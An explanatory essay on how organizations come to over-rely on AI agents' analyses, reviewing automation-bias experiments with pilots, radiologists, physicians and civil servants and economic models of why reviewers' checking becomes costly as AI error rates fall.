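# How organizations come to over-rely on analyses produced by AI agents

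## What over-reliance means and where the idea comes from

Over-reliance on AI means accepting a wrong output from an AI system when a check worth doing would have revealed the mistake. Researchers studied the same failure in cockpits and industrial control rooms decades before computers could write reports. It now happens in offices too, because organizations give analysis work to AI agents. An agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search or code, and returns finished work.

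Suppose a department needs a budget for next year. An agent reads past spending from the accounting ledger, looks up supplier prices, writes code to project salaries, and returns a twenty-page report with a recommended total. The agent is the producer. A finance analyst is the reviewer, who checks the report before anyone uses it. The department's manager is the approver, because the budget takes effect when she signs it. In a small department she is often the reviewer as well. The later users are people who rely on the approved budget, such as those who hire staff within the salary limit. They may never see the ledger, and they have little reason to recheck a figure the manager has signed.

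Suppose the agent has counted one team's salaries twice. The total looks plausible and the report reads well, so the manager signs it. Whether she has over-relied on the agent depends on how much time and effort a check would have taken and what it would probably have revealed.

### Four cases and one rate

A reviewer either accepts an output or rejects it (redoing the work counts as rejecting it), and the output is either right or wrong.

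| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or redoes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Output is wrong | Over-reliance, if a check worth its cost would have shown the error | Appropriate reliance |

Appropriate reliance means telling an agent's correct reports from its incorrect ones, and accepting only the correct ones. A manager who signs everything from an excellent agent will usually be approving correct reports, but she is only complying, and she will also approve the first bad one.

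The usual measure is the over-reliance rate:

over-reliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs

If ten reports contain errors and the reviewer approves eight of them, the over-reliance rate is 80%, however many correct reports the reviewer also saw. Calculating it requires knowing which reports were wrong, which is easy for an experimenter who chose the errors in advance and much harder for an organization in its normal work.

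*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. About ten of them sort answers in roughly this way. Another ten use a stricter scheme, which also needs the participant's own answer from before the advice appears. This matters because people and machines sometimes make the same mistake. Suppose an analyst gets the wrong salary total on her own, then sees that the agent got the same one. The first scheme puts her in the over-reliance cell of the table, but the stricter one doesn't count her because the agent didn't lead her to the error.

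### Why an accepted error can be part of a good policy

The over-reliance rate can mislead. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 budget reports right, and a manager would get 75 right on her own. Working from the agent's drafts, she accepts 83 of the 90 good ones and spoils the other 7 by redoing them. She fixes 2 of the 10 bad ones and accepts the other 8, so she finishes with 85 correct reports. If she had accepted all 100 drafts unread, she would have had 90, so by that comparison she relied on the agent too little. Yet her over-reliance rate is 80%, and she lost more reports by accepting bad drafts than by spoiling good ones. Both facts would suggest that she should be more suspicious of the agent.

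Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to this contradiction in published research and propose a different yardstick. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she goes with the AI when its answer differs from her own:

γ = Pr[final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own answer]

The benchmark is a rational decision-maker who sees the same case, the same two answers and the same stakes, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if her γ is higher than that decision-maker's. Even the rational decision-maker accepts some wrong answers from the AI, because the available evidence favored them.

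The framework also separates two sources of loss. A person can follow the AI too often or too seldom, or she can follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. The manager in the example mostly has the second problem. Ten reports were wrong and she rejected nine, which is about the right number, but seven of those nine were fine. Telling her to reject more or fewer wouldn't help much. Whether she could have chosen better depends on the information available to her.

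So far her checks have been free. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026), a mathematical model of a population of AI users, adds a cost for checking. Each user has three options: do the task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or use the answer and pay to verify it. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), the decider in each of 74 constructed scenarios could pay to test one of two collaborators before the work went ahead. In 32 scenarios, the best choice was to skip the test. In 17, neither test would have lowered later costs even if it had been free. The scenarios are artificial and the deciders were AI models, so the results don't show how often skipping a check is best in real offices, but they do show that always checking can be the wrong rule.

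A manager who misses a $40 error in the stationery line because she decided that checking it wasn't worth an hour of her time has accepted a wrong output under a sensible policy. Accepting the double-counted team is over-reliance in the strict sense if an hour with the payroll records would have exposed the error. A raw over-reliance rate counts both cases, so it is better read as an upper bound on strict over-reliance.

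### Control rooms and cockpits

The worry about whether people can check automated work goes back more than forty years. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, looked at process plants and flight decks where a computer ran normal operations and a person monitored it and took over if something went wrong. The paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Its most serious irony is that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the operator cannot retrace its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

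She also had more mundane reasons for doubt. Laboratory studies of vigilance suggested that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. The classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also lose the skills they need for taking over when they don't use them, so the most reliable plants may need to spend the most on training.

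Not all of this applies to budgets. Bainbridge was writing about people who had seconds or minutes to act, and she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they weren't rushed. A manager reviewing a report may have days, so the half-hour limit on vigilance probably matters less to her. The problem of judging a capable system's work by whether it looks acceptable applies to her much more directly.

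Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the problem in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six that called for a response and gave a wrong directive on six others.

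The researchers defined an omission error as missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. A commission error is following a wrong directive without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, an over-reliance rate of 65%, even though the same screen showed accurate instruments.

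The students did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. Their average guesses were between 81% and 82%, but it was right about 94% of the time, both in giving notice and in giving directives. People can evidently underestimate a system's reliability and still follow it when it is wrong, which is one reason to measure what reviewers do as well as how much they say they trust the tool.

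The abstract of the 1999 paper has the unaided students out-performing the aided ones. That holds for the events on which the aid failed. Over all 100 events, Skitka's report to NASA puts the *aided* students ahead, with 88.67 correct responses to 83.68. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about six fewer on the other twelve. Simply doing whatever the aid indicated would have scored 88, so the students finished almost exactly where blind obedience would have put them. The aid was worth having, and its users added next to nothing to it. (They were undergraduates earning course credit, with no passengers on board, so the exact percentages shouldn't be stretched very far.)

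By this time researchers distinguished automation bias from complacency, though the two look alike from outside. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of seeking and weighing other evidence. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both, which the field had mostly treated separately, and explained them with a single model based on attention. They found that complacency appears when a person has several things to do and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not get rid of it. On this account, a reviewer can become complacent without being lazy, because her attention has gone to the work that seemed to need it.

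Inattention probably doesn't fully explain automation bias. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, report that researchers still disagree about whether bias and complacency are distinct, and that some of the bias comes from people's tendency to save mental effort when making decisions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which a person follows the system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which she knows about the evidence and follows the system anyway. A manager who signs the agent's figure without opening the ledger shows the weak form. If she opens it, sees that the salaries don't match and still signs, she shows the strong form, which is hard to attribute to a lapse of attention. The students' button presses in the flight simulator don't show who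 looked at the gauges, so we can't tell from them which form the students had.

Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the word "over-reliance". They argue that it can mislead people about why errors happen, and that the favored remedies, training and changes in procedure, address only some of the causes. It is safest to use the word to name an outcome without implying a cause.

### Checking a report instead of a score

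A student in the simulator could check the aid by glancing at a gauge that gave a single, always correct reading, but a manager has no comparably quick and reliable way to check a twenty-page budget from an AI agent.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper on human oversight, describes how the checker's job has grown. Older predictive systems gave a single output, such as a risk score, and the checker mainly had to decide whether it was correct. Long texts and code often have no single correct answer to check against. Two competent analysts could disagree about whether the budget should assume that supplier prices will rise by 3% or by 4%, and neither would be making a mistake. Some of what the agent wrote therefore fits neither row of the table. Raees and Papangelis similarly complain that most research uses tasks with a known answer that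 people either accept or reject, and that measures for open-ended output barely exist.

A report can be partly right, even when each statement in it is plainly true or false. If a report makes 40 factual claims and each independently has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98^40, or about 45%, so most such reports would contain at least one error. A manager who corrects two figures and signs the report has accepted the other 38 claims, including any she never looked at. Her over-reliance rate will be very different depending on whether someone counts reports or claims.

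Omissions are also harder to catch. When the cockpit aid gave no alert, the gauge still visibly went into the red. If the agent omits a software contract that renews in March from its report, the manager will notice only if she already knows about the contract or checks the records the agent was supposed to read for her.

The work behind the text can also be hard to check. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. They also describe systems in which several model-driven parts plan, carry out and evaluate the work, so that important information can disappear from view before a person sees any output. An agent's own account of what it did may be misleading too. To find the double-counted team, the manager needs the query that the agent ran on the ledger, because the agent's paragraph about the result won't show her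 the problem, however clear it is.

Verifying an analysis sometimes takes as long as producing it. An analyst who verifies the salary total from scratch pulls the same ledger entries and adds them up again, which is the work the agent was meant to spare her. Bainbridge cites a study that Ephrath reported in 1980, in which performance was worse with computer help because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review for the other likely result, that the harder it is to verify that a system is working correctly, the more likely people are to trust it unduly. If verifying the budget takes nearly as long as drafting it, a manager short of time has little reason to choose verification from the three options. She can check a few lines and leave the rest, but how useful that is depends heavily on which lines she picks.

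## How often people follow wrong advice from decision-support systems

The students in the flight simulator followed most of the aid's wrong directives. People who make such judgments for a living might do better, and researchers have since run comparable tests on doctors, police officers and civil servants. Most of these tests used systems that give a short recommendation about one case, such as a diagnosis or a risk score, and leave the decision to a person.

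To learn how wrong advice affects people, an experimenter needs to measure their accuracy with correct advice, with wrong advice and with no advice. Several prominent experiments did not measure accuracy without advice. If doctors are right in 85% of cases with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice, the wrong advice may have lowered their accuracy by 25 percentage points. But they might also have scored 60% without advice, in which case the correct advice helped and the wrong advice did no harm.

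### Radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from following wrong AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks, with help from what seemed to be a new AI product. The product was fake, and the experimenters controlled its mistakes. It suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms, which gave it some credibility, and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

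Two later experiments also compared readers by experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim and colleagues (2025) had nine readers look for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on brain scans, once alone and once with an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents 15 written descriptions of invented patients. Each description came with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either right or deliberately wrong.

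The table shows how often each group was correct. In the aneurysm study, that means rating a scan as unremarkable despite a false alarm from the AI. For the residents, it means choosing the right next step, such as a biopsy.

| Readers | Comparison | With wrong advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues: inexperienced | 79.7% (right advice) | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% (right advice) | 24.8% |
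| Very experienced | 82.3% (right advice) | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues: inexperienced | 63.3% (no advice) | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% (no advice) | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% (no advice) | 63.3% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues: early-stage residents | 77.3% (right advice) | 45.3% |
| Advanced residents | 90.7% (right advice) | 89.3% |

The most experienced radiologists lost nearly half their accuracy in the first experiment but none in the second, where the advanced residents also lost almost none. With only a few readers in each group, chance could account for some of that, but the errors also differed. The wrong estimates shown to the residents were off by 33 to 80 percentage points, and the case descriptions spelled out the findings in words, so a doctor who had finished her breast-imaging rotation had a good chance of noticing the mismatch. The advanced residents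 rated their confidence in the wrong estimates at a median of 1 out of 5. Choosing a BI-RADS category from an image takes more judgment. Experience probably helps most against errors that an expert can recognize on sight, which may not include a team counted twice in a plausible salary total.

The drop to 19.8% looks like an over-reliance rate of 80%, but it isn't quite that. A radiologist can give a wrong rating without giving the suggested one. The researchers also acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging, that they had not measured how the radiologists did without AI, so the 12 mammograms may simply have been harder. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in diagnosis, adds that 12 errors in 40 cases is far more than systems in clinical use make. (Frequent errors should, if anything, have made the radiologists warier.)

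In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists review 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI advice. When the radiologists saw the wrong advice before reading the image, they followed it 36% of the time. When they read the image first, they gave up a correct first impression after seeing the advice in 34% of cases. Both rates are high enough to matter if the radiologist is there to catch the system's errors.

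A system can also fail by missing something rather than by giving a wrong recommendation, as the cockpit aid did when it stayed silent. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from England's breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers fell from 71% alone to 39% with the AI. Eye tracking also showed slightly fewer fixations per second on these images when readers had the AI. This result is cleaner than the drop in the first experiment because the same people read the same images with and without help. However, the unaided reading always came first, and the set contained far more AI errors than a real clinic would see.

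The same set included 14 false alarms, healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked. Readers cleared 21% of these cases when working alone and 39% when they saw the AI's marks, so on average the wrong marks went with better decisions. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a false alarm unaided. Only two did so after the AI placed three marks on it, with suspicion scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Perhaps the low scores reassured them. Readers did so badly on these images without the AI that most of their mistakes with it would probably have happened anyway.

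People can be this susceptible to wrong advice and still do better with the system than without it. Sánchez describes a Swedish screening trial with 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, with the same specificity. The harm from wrong advice also depends on how often the advice is wrong, which can't be measured with artificially difficult test sets.

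### Physicians and language models

A mark on an image is easy to compare with the image, but advice from a language model comes as fluent prose, often with reasons, which makes it more like an agent's report. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial of such advice, run in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

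Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group had received flawed advice. The group with sound advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Physicians with sound advice put the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice.

Those averages understate the effect, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If these physicians matched the control group's 90.5% on the three sound cases, they put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the three flawed ones, since those two figures average roughly 76%. On that assumption, wrong recommendations lowered accuracy by about 29 points, though the physicians still got most of the flawed cases right. Some of them may never have seen the errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers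 Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether physicians were worse off with the flawed advice than with none. It also had no untrained group, so it shows that training didn't prevent the harm but not how much training may have reduced it.

### Civil servants, police officers and the public

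Evidence from research on government decisions is more mixed. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, on decisions about teachers' employment. Participants given an algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those given an equivalent prediction from a human expert. According to Romeo and Conti's summary, people followed advice selectively: they were more willing to end a low-scoring teacher's contract if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than a Dutch one. However, only the third sample consisted of civil servants, and this pattern did not appear among them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspected that a recent national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm had made officials more cautious.

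A finding of "no automation bias" here means that people did not defer more to a machine than to a human. They might still follow wrong advice from both equally often, and doctors seem to do so. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when the researchers attributed it to a human expert as when they attributed it to an AI. It hardly matters to an organization whether a manager who approved an AI's wrong budget would also have approved a colleague's, but if so, a remedy aimed only at people's beliefs about AI might miss the cause.

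Romeo and Conti identify two more studies that found no automation bias. Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers recommendations about burglaries, cash-machine robberies and stabbings, and Bashkirova and Krpan gave 114 participants recommendations about mental health patients. In both studies, participants tended to accept advice that fitted their own professional judgment and doubt advice that contradicted it, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

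That is some protection if the person already has a sound view of the case. A manager who expects salaries of about $2 million will probably question a total of $3 million. If she has no expectation, she has nothing to compare the wrong figure with. If the agent's error happens to match her own guess, confirmation bias will make her more likely to accept it.

In the largest experiment in this area, which was on national security, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify airplanes and measured how often they switched their answers after seeing a recommendation. Participants with very little background in AI tended to ignore its advice, those with moderate knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most knowledge came closest to relying on it appropriately. Romeo and Conti attribute the over-reliance in the middle group to people who know a little and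 overestimate how much they understand. Many office workers who use AI every week without knowing much about how it works may belong in that group, though this is a guess. The participants were members of the public, not intelligence analysts, and the exercise was short, with no aircraft at risk.

### People who reject good advice

Other studies suggest that professionals often listen to AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% on difficult written cases, and the others had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would apparently have done much better by submitting its answers unchanged.

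The trial didn't measure why the advantage disappeared, so the result may not show under-reliance. Sánchez lists the explanations that Goh and colleagues proposed, which include physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression and physicians prompting the chatbot ineffectively. Ineffective prompting isn't under-reliance if the physician never received the correct answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later randomized trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on tasks where information arrived in stages.

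*Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, an article in Radiology Business, describes a screening trial with 54,991 women in which radiologists discussed each flagged exam and decided whether to call the woman back. They recalled women for 14.2% of the exams that a radiologist had flagged, but only 4.6% of those that the AI had flagged. Yet 22% of the recalls prompted by the AI found cancer, compared with 3.4% of those prompted by a radiologist. For every 1,000 exams flagged by a radiologist, there were 142 recalls and about five cancers found, compared with 46 recalls and about ten cancers for every 1,000 flagged by the AI.

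The radiologists seem to have discounted the AI, but the 22% doesn't prove that they should have recalled many more women. They may have kept the AI's most convincing flags and rightly dismissed the rest, which would raise the success rate of the flags they kept. To find out, someone would have to count the cancers that later appeared among the dismissed exams.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied something closer to office review. Four radiologists checked a first reader's marks on mammograms from 220 women, and could accept, dismiss or add to them. The first reader was sometimes another radiologist and sometimes a commercial AI. The odds that the checkers would overturn a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. They corrected more errors when they knew who or what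 had done the first reading. (The AI's manufacturer is among the authors' affiliations.)

Greater suspicion of the AI explains only part of the difference, because the AI also made errors that were easier to spot. The difference came mainly from the AI's false alarms. The checkers corrected 63% of its false alarms over large harmless calcium deposits, but only 21% of those over harmless masses. Although this group serves as evidence against automation bias, the checkers still let stand 233 of the 446 wrong first readings (52%), counting human and AI first readers together. They overturned only 68 of the 1,314 correct ones.

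*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for over-reliance in ordinary clinical work. When the researchers compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessments with the notes of doctors who had not, they could barely tell them apart. This is evidence against the doctors having copied the assessments wholesale, but the comparison did not test how they would have handled a wrong one.

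Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments to test whether a person and an AI together beat the better of the two alone. On average, the pairs did worse than the better of the two but better than people working without AI. They tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and pairs did better in tasks that involved creating something. Medical Economics quotes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies as similarly finding that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform the AI alone.

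These results are consistent with the experiments on wrong advice. The manager whose review reduced the number of correct budget reports from 90 to 85 also did worse than her agent, and she still accepted most of its incorrect reports.

### How much of this is excess trust

Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies and concluded that trusting a system more than it deserves is central to over-reliance but not sufficient to explain it. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variance in how much people relied on the AI. Klingbeil and colleagues found in a financial game that people who were generally inclined to trust relied on advice somewhat less.

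People also follow advice they think poorly of. Gaube and colleagues gave diagnostic advice on chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians. The radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labeled as coming from AI, but they relied on it anyway. In a study by Bond and colleagues, 30 physicians read heart traces, some of which came with an incorrect automated diagnosis. The physicians were less confident when the diagnosis was wrong, so they seem to have sensed a problem, but accuracy among those who were not cardiology fellows still fell from 86% to 27%.

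Asking people directly why they followed the advice gives similarly mixed results. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they had changed a rating after seeing an AI's output. About a third said the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, about a third said they trusted it more than their own first judgment, and the rest gave another reason or an unclear one. Greater trust in the AI was the main reason only when residents kept their rating but became more confident in it.

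Romeo and Conti point to workload, time pressure and the difficulty of verification as other causes. Their review may have missed studies of under-reliance that use different terms, because they searched for terms such as "automation bias" and "over-reliance". Almost half of their 19,774 participants come from the airplane experiment. They also compared findings without pooling them into an overall estimate, so the review can show that trust leaves much unexplained, but not how much each of the other causes contributes.

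People can be misled by a system even when they trust it exactly as much as it deserves. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when people treat an AI's advice as independent of what they already know. Suppose an analyst starts from even odds that prices will rise, then reads a supplier's letter and raises her estimate to 4 to 1, or 80%. An agent that has read the same letter also reports 4 to 1. If she treats these as two separate pieces of evidence, she multiplies them and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. She should still be at 80%, because the agent's report told her nothing new.

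The paper presents a mathematical model and reports no experiment, but it explains precisely why agreement with an AI can be worth less than it seems. It also shows that when the AI is weak and its evidence overlaps moderately with a person's own, the person can make worse decisions with its advice than without it, even though the advice contains information. The same could well happen when an agent reports on an organization's own records, since the report will often overlap with what the reviewer has read.

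### What carries over to agents' reports

The clinical experiments used trained people, which is unusual in the wider research on reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices and two used people with experience of the subject or of AI. But the professionals usually had no real patient or budget at stake. In practice, they might be more careful than the figures above suggest because the consequences are real, or less careful because they have a long day of other work.

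The tasks were also short. Taib and colleagues' readers spent about half a minute on a mammogram, and the physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient. Experts had settled on one main answer to each case in advance. A twenty-page budget has no such answer, so multiplying a 36% rate of following wrong advice by the number of errors in a report wouldn't give a sensible forecast. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants could record their own answer before they saw the AI's, but a manager reviewing a finished budget usually has no total of her own to compare with the agent's.

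Error rates and duration are probably the biggest obstacles to applying these experiments to AI agents. The experimenters made the advice wrong in 30% to 50% of cases because they needed enough errors to count. A good agent might give a reviewer one seriously wrong report in fifty, so she could go for months without seeing one. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw just ten correct suggestions before the wrong ones began. None of the experiments on wrong advice followed reviewers long enough to find out whether they would keep checking after months of finding almost nothing.

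## When checking stops being worth the reviewer's effort

A reviewer who goes months without finding a serious error has a reason to check less, even if she is neither lazy nor too trusting. Every check takes time she could spend on something else, and the more reliable the agent is, the less likely each check is to find an error.

### The condition for checking

Let p be the chance that a report contains a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to the people who use it. Let d be the chance that a check finds the error, L the loss that finding it avoids, and c the cost of the check. If nobody checks, the expected loss per report is p × L. If someone checks, the organization pays c and still suffers the loss from any error the check misses, which averages p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

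c + p(1 − d)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × d × L > c

Spending an hour checking for the $40 stationery error fails this test if the manager's hour is worth $50, even if she is certain to find the error. The formula is simplified in that it treats a check as all or nothing and assumes that checking never makes a good report worse. It therefore overstates the value of checks by a reviewer who sometimes introduces errors into correct work.

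The condition also depends on whose loss L is. In an invented example, a check costs $50 of the reviewer's time (c) and catches 60% of material errors (d). An error that gets through costs the organization $50,000 and the reviewer $2,000, counting a smaller bonus, some embarrassment and a slightly higher chance of losing her job. Checking is worth its cost only when the error rate is above c ÷ (d × L). That threshold is 50 ÷ (0.6 × 2,000), or about 4.2%, for the reviewer and 50 ÷ (0.6 × 50,000), or about 0.17%, for the organization.

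| Agent's error rate | What a check is worth to the organization | What it is worth to the reviewer | Stake that would keep her checking, c ÷ (p × d) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $3,000 | $120 | $833 |
| 2% | $600 | $24 | $4,167 |
| 0.1% | $30 | $1.20 | $83,333 |

When an agent is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer would spend $50 of effort to protect $24 of her own interests, so she approves the analysis without checking it. The organization loses a check worth $600 to it. This is over-reliance in the strict sense, but nobody has acted irrationally, and the reviewer may know the agent's exact error rate and have no bias toward machines. At an error rate of 0.1%, her interests and the organization's no longer conflict, because a check is then worth less than $50 to the organization too.

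The reviewer probably has less at stake than the full penalty for missing an error, such as a double-counted salary, because she is penalized only if someone discovers the error and traces it to her. If that happens with one missed error in four, a penalty that would hurt her as much as losing $8,000 gives her a stake of only $2,000.

The same reasoning applies if her alternative is to redo the work rather than check it. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives the condition under which a rational person accepts an AI's answer:

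AI's accuracy ≥ her accuracy − (cost of her effort ÷ what she gains by being right instead of wrong)

If redoing an analysis costs an analyst $200 of effort and $2,000 depends on the result, redoing it is worthwhile only if she is more than 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the agent. An analyst who would be right 90% of the time will therefore accept the work of an agent that is right 80% of the time, even though she knows she is better at the task.

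### The price of keeping people checking

An organization could try to close the gap by paying for good results. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied how the cost of doing so changes as the AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary in Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep a person vigilant rises sharply as errors become rarer, so a rational organization may delay adopting a better system, stop requiring human review, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better."

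The last column of the table shows part of the reason, but a bonus makes things worse. Suppose the organization pays the reviewer for every report that turns out to be free of material errors. Checking raises her chance of earning the bonus by only p × d, so the bonus has to be at least c ÷ (p × d), or $4,167 at a 2% error rate, to make checking worth her effort. If she checks, 99.2% of the reports will be free of material errors, most of them without her help, and the organization will pay an average of about $4,130 per report for checks worth $600 each. At a 10% error rate, it would pay about $800 per report for checks worth $3,000 each.

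Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, formalize the problem and treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case. In their model, the employer can see whether the finished output is correct but not how hard the reviewer works. Both sides are rational, pay can't be negative, and the reviewer knows the AI's error rate, p, and how much her effort improves her chance of catching an error. If she is indifferent to risk and her pay depends linearly on accuracy, sustaining any given level of effort costs the employer at least a constant times 1/p. Basing pay only on randomly checked reports doesn't avoid this.

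They also prove that no other payment rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem, but this second result is weaker than it may sound. For a reviewer indifferent to risk, the minimum pay grows with the logarithm of 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold but its logarithm only triples. Pay must still grow without limit as the error rate approaches zero, though perhaps slowly enough for an organization to afford. The theorem gives only a lower bound on pay and doesn't show that any practical scheme gets close to it. They propose planting errors and rewarding reviewers for catching them, so that the reward no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

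Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a similar conclusion in a different way. They assume that AI makes acceptable work much easier but careful work only somewhat easier. Suppose acceptable work used to cost a worker $200 of effort and careful work $300, and AI cuts these to $20 and $200. The extra effort of being careful then rises from $100 to $180. If acceptable work succeeds 90% of the time and careful work always succeeds, the payment for success that a firm must offer to make care worthwhile for the worker rises from $1,000 to $1,800. Some firms in the model respond by offering jobs that demand less care and pay less, even when the careful job would create more value overall.

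These results are all theoretical. They show how pay and effort would interact if reviewers reasoned this way, but not how many do. Professional pride could keep a reviewer checking long after the pay stopped justifying the effort, and in the models, that pride would be part of her stake.

### Small differences in checking skill

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let the reviewer's skill vary, which the discussion so far has held fixed. In their model, a worker decides whether to do a task herself or give it to an AI, and how much effort to put into verifying the AI's output. If she detects an error, she redoes the whole task. Workers differ in how well they detect errors for a given amount of checking, and in how easily they can do the task themselves.

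A worker's best choice is always to do all the work by hand, delegate all of it without verifying, or delegate all of it and verify. She never gains by mixing manual work with delegation, because each extra task she delegates changes her payoff by the same amount. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating all of them. A tiny difference between two workers can therefore lead one to do everything by hand and the other to delegate everything.

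In the paper's illustrative settings, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. Workers are scored from 0 to 1 on two skills, doing the task with little effort and checking the AI's work. By the paper's formulas, a worker who scores 0.8 on the first skill switches from doing the task herself to delegating it when her checking skill is about 0.35. Just below that level, she does everything herself and is right 75% of the time. Just above it, she delegates everything, puts a lot of effort into checking, catches about 35% of the AI's errors and is right about 74% of the time, so the institution is slightly worse off with the better checker.

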